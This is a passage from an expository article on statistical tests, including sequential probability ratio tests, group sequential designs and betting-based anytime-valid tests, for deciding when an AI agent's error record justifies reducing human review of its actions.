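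### Testing many types of action

An owner may also test each type of action separately, so that an agent can earn autonomy for drafting replies before it earns it for issuing refunds. Suppose there are 100 types, the agent is at the unacceptable rate for every type, and each test has a 5% false-loosening risk. On average, five types will pass wrongly. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Taneja and Weber give these figures for their own design, which keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and action type and does not correct for the number of combinations.

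This is the worst case, because good action types cannot pass falsely. If only 20 of the 100 were at the unacceptable rate, there would be one false pass on average and a 64% chance of at least one. *Multiple significance tests*, a note on the problem in medical research, gives the same numbers for 20 tests of effects that don't exist. If the tests are related, for example because the same model error affects several action types, the averages still hold but the chance of at least one false pass changes.

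Whether the owner needs stricter tests depends on how much harm a false pass can do. If each one does a little harm and the harms simply add up, five in 100 is the risk the owner already accepted for each type. If a single wrongly released type could do serious damage, the 99.4% chance of at least one false pass matters more, and a 5% risk per test is far too high.

### A promotion rule that compares windows

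*The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja, has a more elaborate promotion rule than a count of clean actions. The rule uses an agent's correction rate on one skill, measured over separate windows of equal length. The rate in the latest window must be lower than the rate three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed threshold. If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, enough of the outputs must also score well. A person must then authorise the promotion.

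The paper doesn't derive a window length or a threshold, and it gives no probability of promoting a bad agent. As a plausible example, suppose each window is one day's 200 actions, the threshold is 1% (two corrections), reviewers correct every failure, and there is no scorer. An agent whose failure rate stays at 2% meets the threshold in 24% of windows. Also requiring improvement lowers this only to 19%, because random variation alone makes one window better than another 43% of the time.

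That requirement does much more harm to good agents. An agent steady at 0.5% meets the threshold in 92% of windows, but it meets both conditions at only 34% of checks because it has little room to improve. If it had no corrections three windows earlier, it cannot pass, however well it does now.

The rule also doesn't limit the number of checks. The first comparison is possible on the fourth day. By the sixth day, 48% of 2% agents and 72% of 0.5% agents will have qualified at least once, rising to 82% and 98% by the tenth day. A stricter threshold only delays the problem. If the rule allowed no corrections, a 2% agent would qualify at only 1.7% of checks, but its chance of qualifying at least once would be just over 5% after three checks.

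Separate windows are sensible because a rolling window would allow a look after every output. The person who authorises promotions could also stop a bad one, if they examine the whole record and not just the window that triggered the request. Automatic demotion limits how long a mistaken promotion lasts, but not how often one happens. The paper's pilot does not show how common mistaken promotions would be, because it measured ways of improving output quality, on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and reported no confidence intervals or significance tests.

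Comparing recent results with older ones causes another problem when the work changes. If this week's requests are easier, the correction rate falls even though the agent is no better. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* tested a similar situation by comparing new results with an out-of-date baseline. Every method, including those designed to withstand peeking, then admitted between 65% and 99% of useless skills. The paper concludes that running both sides of the comparison at the same time matters more than the choice of test.

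### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that looking at data can weaken the evidence. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Suppose two owners each have a record of 456 actions with four failures. One planned to stop at 456 actions, and the other checked after every action. Their agents did the same things, so it seems odd to draw different conclusions because the owners had different plans. Edwards and colleagues wrote in a well-known 1963 paper that researchers may properly go on gathering data "until a point has been proven or disproven".

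*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof that the stopping rule doesn't change the Bayesian posterior. A stopping rule uses only the data so far, so anyone who knows the data and the rule already knows that testing stopped there. Given the data and the rule, stopping has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of Bayes' theorem. The proof requires a prior that doesn't depend on the data or the stopping rule.

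This is a strong argument against the restarting clean-run rule, which discards every failure before the final run. An agent with a 2% failure rate that passes after 965 actions will have failed about 19 times. That full record is about 160,000 times as likely from a 2% agent as from a 0.5% agent, so a Bayesian choosing between those two rates would keep reviewing. When only two rates are possible, Bayesian stopping also limits the false-loosening risk. Hendriksen and colleagues show that if the owner waits until the data are 20 times as likely under the good rate as under the bad one, a bad agent has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the owner checks the data.

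The guarantee is weaker for real agents, which can have any failure rate. Suppose an owner initially treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and loosens review once the posterior probability of a rate below 2% reaches 95%. An agent with no failures reaches that threshold after 148 actions, and one with a single failure reaches it after 235. Each of these points comes one action sooner than the matching peeking point at the start of this section. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% therefore has about a 12% chance of passing by action 455, and it is certain to pass eventually if checking continues without limit.

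If agents really came from that prior, the posterior would still be correct, and at least 95% of those that passed would have failure rates below 2%. But the prior also implies that half of all agents fail on most of their actions, and few organisations would test agents like those. If most of the agents that reach a test have failure rates close to 2%, mistaken passes will be much more common than the posterior implies. If every agent's failure rate were exactly 2%, every pass would be a mistake, even though the posterior probability of a rate below 2% was 95% each time.

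De Heide and Grünwald (2017) showed the difference by simulation in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They sampled until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or they had 25 observations. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the stated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the odds at early stops were too high on average, and the mismatch was much worse than with a fixed sample size. They also asked several Bayesians who use a standard prior for yes-or-no data whether they would accept a bet that the prior made favourable. Most refused, so they evidently used the prior for convenience and did not believe it.

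*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends reporting how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other, since this measure does not depend on the stopping rule and is harder to misuse. But it accepts that the chance of a false positive depends on when the researcher stops, so anyone who wants to control that chance still has to plan for this.

An owner with good records of many similar agents can build a realistic prior, and the posterior then estimates how many of the agents that pass are bad, which the false-loosening risk does not measure. With a new agent and little history, the prior is mostly a guess. Hendriksen and colleagues accept Bayesian stopping for exploratory work, but they write that most researchers making high-stakes decisions would want an error limit that holds for every possible version of the hypothesis, not only on average over the prior. The 5%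 in the worked example is such a limit, because it applies to any agent at 2%, however rare the owner believes such agents are.

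## The sequential probability ratio test and its hardware test plans

A tester can safely check the record after every action if the test is designed for it. The best-known design of this kind is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). After each action, the tester updates a number that compares two explanations of the record, and stops when that number reaches either of two preset limits.

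The sequential probability ratio test grew out of weapons testing during the Second World War, when the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University advised the US military on questions such as which of two projectile designs was better. The standard method was to fire the designs in pairs for a fixed number of rounds. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's recollection that a Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, thought this wasteful because an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few thousand rounds or even a few hundred. Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem, so they took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald. In Wallis's account, which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces, Wald first suspected that such tests would be less powerful than existing ones. A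 day later he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them.

### Building the test

The test updates a likelihood ratio after each action. In the worked example, this is the probability of the agent's record if it fails on 0.5% of actions, divided by the probability of the same record if it fails on 2%. The ratio starts at 1. A clean action has a probability of 0.995 at the lower failure rate and 0.98 at the higher one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. A failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, so one failure is much stronger evidence than one clean action.

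After each action there are three possible outcomes:

- If the ratio is at or above the upper limit, the owner loosens review.
- If it is at or below the lower limit, the owner keeps full review.
- Otherwise the test continues with another action.

Wald's upper limit is the chance that a good agent should pass divided by the chance that a bad one may pass, or 0.90/0.05 = 18. A good agent is at least 18 times as likely as a bad one to produce any given record that reaches this limit. This holds for every passing record, so a bad agent's total chance of passing is at most one-eighteenth of a good agent's. If 90% of good agents pass, at most 5% of bad ones do. The lower limit, derived in the same way, is the tolerated chance of keeping review for a good agent divided by the required chance of keeping it for a bad one, or 0.10/0.95 = 0.105.

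Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The score starts at zero, each clean action adds 0.0152, and each failure subtracts 1.386. The owner loosens review when the score reaches ln 18, or 2.890, and keeps review as it is when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.251. An agent with no failures reaches the upper limit after 191 actions (2.890/0.0152, rounded up). Each failure cancels about 91 clean actions.

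The owner can work all this out in advance, and the reviewers then need only a tally and a table:

| Failures so far | Loosen review at action | Keep full review if the latest failure came by action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191 | – |
| 1 | 283 | – |
| 2 | 375 | 36 |
| 3 | 468 | 128 |
| 4 | 560 | 220 |
| 5 | 652 | 313 |

Suppose an agent fails at actions 60 and 150. After the first failure, the earliest it can pass is action 283. A second failure ends the test only if it happens by action 36, so this one moves the earliest pass to action 375 instead. If the agent makes no more mistakes, its owner loosens review at that point, a little under two days after the test began.

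Requiring a single run of 149 actions without a failure also limits the false-loosening risk to 5%, but that test rejects an agent at its first failure. The SPRT requires 42 more failure-free actions because an agent that fails once or twice can still pass. It also keeps every failure in the score until the test ends, unlike the rule that restarts the count after each failure.

### How long it takes

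Wald also approximated the average length of the test as the average final score divided by the average change in score per action. A good agent should finish at 2.890 nine times in ten and at −2.251 one time in ten, for an average of 2.376. Its score rises by an average of 0.00818 per action, so the test should take about 290 actions. For a bad agent, the average final score is −1.994 and the average change is −0.01284, which gives about 155 actions. The fixed-length test with similar risks takes up to 460 actions.

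These figures are too low because they assume that the score stops exactly on a limit, when it usually goes past (overshoot). The overshoot is tiny at the upper limit, since a clean action raises the ratio by only 1.5%. But a failure divides the ratio by four and can carry it far below the lower limit. Counting all the sequences of clean actions and failures that the table allows gives average test lengths of about 311 actions for the good agent and 191 for the bad one.

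Overshoot also changes the risks. By the same count, the test keeps review for 6.4% of good agents, well under the tolerated 10%, and loosens it for 5.2% of bad agents, slightly over the tolerated 5%. The other 93.6% of good agents pass, and a bad agent is about one-eighteenth as likely to pass as a good one, which gives the 5.2%.

*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that Wald's limits keep the two risks together at or below the sum of their targets, which here is 15%. Each risk alone can slightly exceed its target, up to 5.6% for false loosening and 10.5% for missed loosening. Common statistical software nevertheless uses these limits. An owner who needs a firm 5% can use the more conservative limits of 1/0.05 = 20 and 0.10, which hold both risks at or below their targets. In the worked example, an agent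 with no failures would then pass after 198 actions instead of 191.

The effect is larger when each observation carries more information. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests on two very different distributions, with target risks of 5% and 10%. The tests took fewer than two observations on average, and the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. Error rates this far below target mean that the tests collected more data than they needed to meet their targets.

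### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem and its limits

The main argument for the SPRT is a theorem about choosing between two simple hypotheses, such as failure rates of exactly 0.5% and exactly 2%. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves that, whichever hypothesis is true, no test whose two error risks are no higher than the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* reports that in many cases the SPRT needs, on average, at least 50% fewer observations than a fixed-length test.

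The saving in the worked example is smaller. The fixed test can also stop early, at the fifth failure, so it uses 452 actions on average for a good agent and 247 for a bad one. The SPRT uses about 31% fewer actions than this for good agents and 23% fewer for bad ones. The theorem compares tests by their actual risks, and Wald's limits do not give exactly the 5% and 10% target risks, so a test with slightly different limits might meet those targets with fewer actions.

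The theorem covers average test length only at the two chosen failure rates. An agent with a rate between them produces mixed evidence, so its score can stay between the limits for a long time. In the worked example, an agent that fails on 1% of its actions takes 383 actions on average, more than either the good agent or the bad one. About 5% of such agents would still be under test after 1,000 actions, or five working days. Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that, for some pairs of rates, the average test for an agent between them is longer than the fixed-length test.

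Hardware tests also take longest, on average, when an item's reliability falls between the acceptable and unacceptable levels. *Sequential Testing* (Schmuhl, 1972), a US Army report on testing vehicles and their parts, gives the example of an item that should average 500 hours between failures and is unacceptable at 320. If the risks of rejecting a good item and accepting a bad one are both 20%, the expected test time is about 3,590 hours for an item that averages 500 hours, 3,090 for one that averages 320, and 3,840 for one that averages 397.

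Mathematicians have looked for a test that minimizes the average number of actions needed at the failure rate where that average is highest. Gary Lorden's solution, the 2-SPRT, runs two one-sided tests at once, using a third rate between the other two, say 1%. One test compares 1% with 2% and loosens review if the evidence against 2% is strong enough. The other compares 1% with 0.5% and keeps review if the evidence against 0.5% is strong enough. The first to finish decides the result. With evidence limits of 20 for the first test and 10 for the second, an agent with no failures would need 296 actions to pass, 105 more than in the ordinary SPRT. But the 2-SPRT always ends within 988 actions, because the failure counts for passing and failing converge as the test goes on.

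An ordinary SPRT has no such maximum. It ends with probability 1, but nobody can predict when, which makes it hard to book reviewers or plan a release. Even a good agent has nearly a one-in-five chance of needing more than 460 actions. Most practical plans therefore use truncation, in which the tester sets a maximum length or number of failures and a rule for deciding the result if the test reaches that limit.

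### Hardware plans for failures per hour

Hardware testers usually count failures over hours of operation and measure reliability by the mean time between failures (MTBF). The Department of Defense handbook calls the acceptable value the upper test MTBF and the unacceptable value the lower test MTBF. The discrimination ratio is the upper value divided by the lower. For the agent in the worked example, the equivalent figures are 200 and 50 actions between failures.

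If equipment fails at a constant rate, the number of failures in a given time follows the Poisson distribution. With an upper MTBF of θ₀ and a lower MTBF of θ₁, the probability ratio after r failures in t hours is

(θ₀/θ₁)^r × e^(−(1/θ₁ − 1/θ₀)t).

The handbook puts the probability for bad equipment in the numerator of this ratio, so the ratio rises with each failure and falls with each hour without one. A high value leads to rejection and a low one to acceptance.

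In the handbook's worked example, the upper MTBF is 200 hours, the lower is 100, and both risks are 10%. The acceptance limit is 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Wald's rejection limit would be 0.90/0.10, or 9, but the handbook corrects for truncation by multiplying it by (d + 1)/2d, where d is the discrimination ratio. The corrected limit is 6.75. Equipment with no failures passes after about 439 hours, and each failure adds about 139 hours to the required time. The test rejects equipment that fails three times in the first 34 hours or four times in the first 173.

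The truncation point is set at the smallest number of failures for which a fixed-length test could meet both risks. Here the truncation point is 15 failures or 2,060 hours, whichever comes first. Equipment that reaches 2,060 hours with no more than 14 failures passes. The truncation point thus defines a complete fixed-length test, which the sequential limits can end early. Without truncation or the correction, the formulas in Schmuhl give average test lengths of about 1,150 hours for good equipment and 910 hours for bad.

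The handbook provides eight ready-made sequential plans. It lists the true risks of each, since truncation moves them away from their targets:

| Plan | Discrimination ratio | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-D | 1.5 | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| II-D | 1.5 | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| III-D | 2 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| IV-D | 2 | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| V-D | 3 | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| VI-D | 3 | 18.2% | 19.2% |
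| VII-D | 1.5 | about 32% | about 32% |
| VIII-D | 2 | 29.3% | 29.9% |

Plans VII-D and VIII-D are short tests for programmes that lack time or money. None of the eight plans would suit the worked example, because its owner tolerates a consumer's risk of only 5% and every plan's is above 10%.

In a second example from the handbook, the government buys aircraft parts in monthly batches. The upper MTBF is 100 hours, the lower MTBF is 50, and the target risks are 20%, so Plan IV-D applies. In one case, the equipment fails at 50, 90, 120, 250 and 390 hours. None of these failures comes early enough for the plan to reject the batch, which passes at 487 hours. In another case, the first three failures come at the same times, but the fourth comes at 150 hours. The plan rejects this batch because it has four failures by 173 hours.

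The batch that passed averaged about 97 hours between failures, but its 80% lower confidence limit was only 52 hours. The test showed that the parts probably exceeded the unacceptable level of 50 hours, but it did not show that they reached 100 hours.

The handbook also covers managers who want to stop a test early because of schedule pressure. It says they should not stop a test that is heading for rejection. If the test is heading for acceptance, they may accept early, but only after calculating the consumer's risk at that point and checking that it hasn't grown too much. In the worked example, an agent with 150 clean actions has a likelihood ratio of about 9.8. If the owner set the passing threshold at that ratio, the test would have a false-loosening risk of nearly 10%.

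### Truncating the worked example

The handbook's method for finding the truncation point also works for the agent. With 200 and 50 actions between failures, and risks of 10% and 5%, it truncates the test at five failures or 486 actions. The owner uses the earlier table for up to three failures. An agent that reaches action 486 with four failures passes, but a fifth failure at any point ends the test and review stays in place.

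This table compares the original SPRT, the truncated version with the same limits, and the 460-action test that allows four failures and stops at the fifth:

| True failure rate | SPRT passes | Average actions | Truncated SPRT passes | Average actions | Fixed test passes | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 311 | 89% | 286 | 92% | 452 |
| 1% | 56% | 383 | 49% | 292 | 51% | 394 |
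| 2% | 5.2% | 191 | 5.7% | 173 | 4.7% | 247 |

Truncation shortens the test at every rate, most of all for agents at 1%. But it raises the missed-loosening risk from 6.4% to 10.5% and the false-loosening risk from 5.2% to 5.7%, both slightly too high. The owner could fix this by raising the upper limit to 20 and allowing a somewhat longer maximum. A computer can calculate a truncated test's actual risks in well under a second, so anyone planning one should check them rather than rely on its design targets.

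A planner can also start from the maximum test length. In Schmuhl's example, the army can test an engine for at most 2,000 hours, and the engine must average at least 151 hours between failures. With a consumer's risk of 1% and a producer's risk of 10%, the test ends in rejection at the sixth failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an engine must average 634 hours between failures, more than four times the minimum. If the agent's owner could spare only two days, or 400 actions, the same method would allow three failures. The agent would need a failure rate of about 0.44%, instead of 0.5%, to have a 90% chance of passing.

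For agents, the truncated test mainly saves reviewers' time. If a good agent takes 200 actions a day, the test saves less than a day on average. The saving matters more if an expert needs half an hour to check each action, or if the agent takes only ten actions a day and the fixed test would last more than nine weeks.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The Department of Defense plans assume a constant failure rate, which for an agent means that every action has the same chance of failure. Recent research has examined whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works through a task.

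Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure throughout a task. If a long task consists of many equal steps, each with the same independent chance of ruining it, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, just as a radioactive atom's chance of survival falls with time. The agent's half-life would then be the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for the task. Tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long.

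*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that agents' risk of failure can appear to decline during a task even when it is constant within every task, if some tasks are harder than others. Agents tend to fail hard tasks early, so the attempts that last longest are mostly on easy ones, and the average risk falls. In simulated data with a constant risk, the usual analysis found a steep decline. Zhao reports that researchers who fitted more flexible curves seemed to find a declining risk in the best models, and that Ord changed position accordingly, but those curves could also come from agents with a constant risk on each task.

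Zhao then tested directly whether steps get harder inside longer tasks. In four experiments with two open-weight models, each model did the same task at two lengths, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the shared early steps in all four experiments. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. The drop is still a reason for caution, because an agent whose review was loosened after short tasks may fail on a larger share of its actions in longer ones.

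Variation between tasks does less harm to a test of the agent's overall failure rate. If each action comes independently from the same mix of easy and hard work, the chance of failure is the average over the mix, and the SPRT works as designed. The SPRT can give the wrong result when hard work arrives in blocks. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of its actions from Monday to Thursday and on 8% on Fridays, when it closes the week's accounts. Its average failure rate is 2%, the unacceptable rate, but an SPRT that starts on Monday has about a 92% chance of passing the agent before Friday.

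The fixed test has the same weakness, since it ends on Wednesday, but the SPRT is more likely to miss a change in the work because it can pass an agent in less than a day. The owner can set a minimum period, such as a full week, and loosen review only if the score is at or above the upper limit when the period ends or later. This gives up some of the time saved but does not weaken the protection against bad agents, because an agent with a steady 2% failure rate has at most a one-in-eighteen chance of ever reaching that limit.

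Clustered failures are harder to handle, because if one misunderstanding causes ten actions in a row to fail, multiplying the ratio by 0.25 for each one counts the same evidence ten times. Long runs without failures can likewise overstate the evidence that the agent is reliable. Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the limits still work for dependent observations if the tester calculates the likelihood ratio correctly, but the formulas for average test length do not. That calculation requires a model of how failures depend on one another, which few owners have. As with fixed-length tests, it is usually easier to test whole tasks instead of actions.

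### Sequential tests in agent development

Developers have begun to use the SPRT on agents, mostly before release. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. It runs the agent repeatedly on a test scenario and marks each run as acceptable or not, using an automated check, a second model or a written specification. The SPRT then compares two pass rates, such as 90% for an unchanged agent and 80% for one that has become worse. The result can also be inconclusive, in which case developers need to collect more data.

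The evaluation covered five models and three kinds of work (online shopping, customer support and writing code) in 7,605 trials, which cost $227 in total. Most of the trials measured how much the agents' behaviour varied. A separate comparison of testing methods used four of the models, and in it the SPRT needed 22 runs, compared with 100 for the fixed baseline test. Both tests were designed for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a decline.

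That saving comes from an unusually easy case, in which every agent passed every run. Each SPRT stopped at exactly 22 runs, the fewest consecutive passes its limit allowed. The paper reports no detection by either pass-or-fail method, because the pass rate never declined. The comparison shows how quickly the SPRT clears an agent that never fails, but not how long it takes when an agent sometimes fails or how often it misses a real decline. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

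The paper's theoretical example suggests a smaller saving. For pass rates of 90% and 80%, Bhardwaj compares a fixed test of 109 runs with an SPRT that averages 52 runs if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has become worse. However, the paper's own formulas give an average of about 54 runs in both cases, which is still about half the length of the fixed test.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a similar saving, but most of it comes from the choice of baseline. The paper calculates that an SPRT needs about 58 sessions to tell a 95% success rate from an 85% one, against 184 for a fixed sample. The fixed sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that doesn't use the two rates. An ordinary binomial test with both risks at 5% would need only about 100 sessions.

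AgentAssay's results also don't carry over directly to decisions about human review. Its trials are repeated runs of prepared scenarios, and it doesn't use intervention rates or other records of what reviewers did. Its standard of evidence is also much looser. After 22 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 13%. That may be enough to catch a badly broken update, but it is more than six times the unacceptable rate in the worked example.

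Repeated runs may also not be independent. Bhardwaj warns that some model providers store answers and return them for repeated inputs, so 22 passes might include many copies of one answer. A provider might also update the model partway through a test. Bhardwaj proposes varying the models' settings between runs and finishing each test quickly. Quick tests make sense before release, when the aim is to judge one version of an agent on one scenario, but they make less sense for live work.

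## Tests that remain valid at every look

Most owners check an agent's record only at certain times, such as at the end of each day, when a manager asks, or when the reviewers' contract runs out. Group sequential designs control the false-loosening risk over a few looks planned in advance. Anytime-valid tests control it no matter how often the owner checks or when they stop, but these tests need more data.

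### Planned looks

Clinical trials use group sequential designs because an outside committee reviews the results a few times while patients are still joining. To keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%, the committee demands stronger evidence than a trial with one analysis would need. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the p-value thresholds of three designs with five looks. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if the treatment does nothing. Pocock's design requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires one below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold starts very low and rises to about 0.04 at the last look.

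The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming designs originally needed a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, as *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* explains. Lan and DeMets removed that requirement with error spending, in which a function sets how much of the tolerated risk a test may have used once a fraction t of the planned data is in. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two of these spending functions. The Pocock type, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), uses the total risk α fairly evenly. The O'Brien–Fleming type, 2(1 − Φ(z/√t)), uses almost none of it early on. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.96 for a total risk of 5%.

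Suppose the owner in the worked example plans looks after 200, 400 and 600 actions. The table shows how much of the 5% false-loosening risk each function releases by each look, the failures the agent may have had, and the risk actually used:

| Actions | Pocock type: risk released | Failures allowed | Risk used | O'Brien–Fleming type: risk released | Failures allowed | Risk used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
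| 200 | 2.3% | 0 | 1.8% | 0.07% | cannot pass | 0% |
| 400 | 3.8% | 2 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2 | 1.3% |
| 600 | 5% | 5 | 3.9% | 5% | 6 | 4.9% |

The number of failures allowed at each look is set so that an agent with a 2% failure rate has a total chance of passing no greater than the budget released so far. Such an agent has a 1.8% chance of no failures on the first day, which is within the Pocock-type budget of 2.3%. It has another 0.9% chance of not passing that day but having no more than two failures in total by action 400. Allowing three failures would raise its total chance of passing to 5.1%, above the 3.8% released by then. The O'Brien–Fleming-type budget for the first day is less than 1.8%, so no agent can pass that day, even with no failures.

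Both plans keep the missed-loosening risk below the owner's 10% limit. The Pocock type passes 93% of good agents and needs 385 actions on average to do so, while the O'Brien–Fleming type passes 97% and needs 465. Either can require up to 600 actions, compared with 460 for the fixed test. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols* illustrates the usual tradeoff between maximum and average sample size for continuous outcomes. With three looks, Pocock's design can need 15% more data than a fixed test but uses 28% less on average if the treatment works. O'Brien and Fleming's design can need 1.6% more but uses 20% less on average.

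Much trial software finds these thresholds by treating the results as normally distributed, which is unsafe when failures are few. In a single look at the 5% level, a test using the normal approximation would accept an agent after 133 actions with no failures, although an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 6.8% chance of such a run. At 200 actions the approximation errs in the other direction, giving a 2.2% chance of a clean run when the true chance is 1.8%. Estimating the spread from the data is worse, because an agent with no failures has an estimated spread of zero, so a single clean action would look conclusive. Research on yes-or-no outcomes has often concentrated on exact calculations for this reason, according to *Exact group sequential designs for two-arm experiments with Poisson distributed outcome variables*.

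Error spending lets the owner change when looks happen. If the second look is delayed until action 430, the owner recalculates the released risk for that point. But the timing must not depend on the results, so an owner can't add a look because yesterday's results were good. An owner can abandon a hopeless test and keep full review without raising the false-loosening risk, although a few good agents will lose their chance to pass.

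Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used error spending, with looks planned at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. The results crossed the stopping boundary at the first look, after 174 of the 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, and the investigators stopped enrolling.

### Betting against a bad agent

Anytime-valid tests are based on betting. The owner starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the agent fails on at least 2% of its actions. As in the SPRT, each clean action multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.98 (about 1.015) and each failure multiplies it by 0.25. The owner loosens review when the stake reaches 20.

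If the agent's true failure rate is 2%, the bet is fair because the average multiplier is 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. For any failure rate p, the average is 1.0153 − 0.7653p, so the owner loses money on average when p exceeds 2%. The failure rate can change from action to action, and the bet still never favours the owner as long as the rate stays at 2% or more.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on the false-loosening risk. Suppose the owner stops betting when the stake first reaches 20 or at action n, whichever comes first. No bet was favourable, so the average final stake is at most 1. Let q be the chance that the stake reached 20. Since the stake cannot be negative, the average final stake is at least 20q. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. The argument works for every n, so if the agent is bad, the stake has at most a 5%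 chance of ever reaching 20.

The limit is close to the true risk for an agent at exactly 2%, because the stake barely overshoots 20. An agent at 3% has about a 0.4% chance of ever passing.

Statisticians call the running stake an e-process. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that the "e" stands for both evidence and expectation. In their general definition, an e-process is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every version of the claim being tested. It allows an owner to stop a test for any reason, resume it next month or extend it after disappointing results, without having planned to.

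### The price of looking at any time

A perfect agent needs 198 actions to pass, compared with 149 under the fixed test that allows no failures. The difference is about a quarter of a day's work, and it grows with each failure:

| Failures so far | Length of a single planned test | Action at which the stake can reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 198 |
| 1 | 236 | 290 |
| 2 | 313 | 382 |
| 3 | 386 | 475 |
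| 4 | 456 | 567 |

The middle column describes five different tests, and an owner must choose one before starting. Using whichever test the agent meets first is the peeking that raised the risk to nearly 12%. The last column describes a single test, which the agent passes at the first row it satisfies.

Clean runs understate how many extra actions the betting test needs, because most good agents fail at least once before they pass. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate takes 367 actions on average to pass. Only 74% of such agents have passed by action 460, when the fixed test passes 92%. By action 600, 88% have passed, compared with 93% or 97% under the designs with three planned looks. An owner who can commit to dates should probably use planned looks. The betting test is worth the extra actions when nobody can say in advance who will look at the record, or when.

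The betting test is an SPRT with an upper limit of 20 and no lower limit. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves the equivalence for its own certificate, which matches Wald's test exactly when the bet is the best one for the agent's true rate. In the paper's checks, the share of false certificates never exceeded 4.71% for any permitted bet size.

Without a lower limit, the test never ends in a decision to keep full review; an agent has either passed or not passed yet. This suits agents below the acceptable rate, which are certain to pass eventually, but it also gives agents in the gap more time to pass. An agent at 1% is also certain to pass, after about 2,600 actions (13 days) on average, and one at 1.5% has about a 22% chance of ever passing. If the owner finds these chances too high, they should set a maximum length, which cannot weaken the 5% guarantee.

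### Choosing the bet

For an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, the multipliers 1.015 and 0.25 make the stake grow fastest on a logarithmic scale. The owner rarely knows the true rate, but a wrong guess makes the test slower, not unsafe, because a bet based on any rate below 2% is fair against a 2% agent and unfavourable against a worse one.

Suppose the owner bets on a rate of 0.1% instead. A clean run of 157 actions is now enough, but one failure cuts the stake to a twentieth of its value. The most extreme bet is on a rate of zero. Each clean action then multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, and the stake reaches 20 after 149 clean actions, just as in the old clean-run test. The first failure reduces the stake to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

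Instead of guessing the rate, we can estimate it before each bet and base the bet on the estimate. The estimate must use only past actions, and it needs slight smoothing so that an error-free start doesn't put the whole stake at risk. *Reward Maximization for Pure Exploration* (2024) uses such bets and shows that they reduce to Wald's test if the estimate equals the true rate.

The owner can also split the stake equally between bets on 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. A clean run then passes after 187 actions instead of 198, while an agent with one failure passes at action 313 instead of 290. The split bet is an average of fair bets, so it is also fair. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes about twice as fast as under the original bet, because a third of the stake is bet on that rate. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) spreads bets over a grid in the same way to certify which answer a language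 model gives most often. That answer can still be wrong, so the certificate does not justify reducing review.

Bets can also account for how serious each failure is. Each action gets a score x from 0 (sound) to 1 (worst), and the stake is multiplied by 1 + λ(0.02 − x), where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.765 and scores of only 0 or 1, this is the original bet. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops this form for any quantity with known limits. The test then concerns average severity, so the owner would have to restate the 2% as an average severity.

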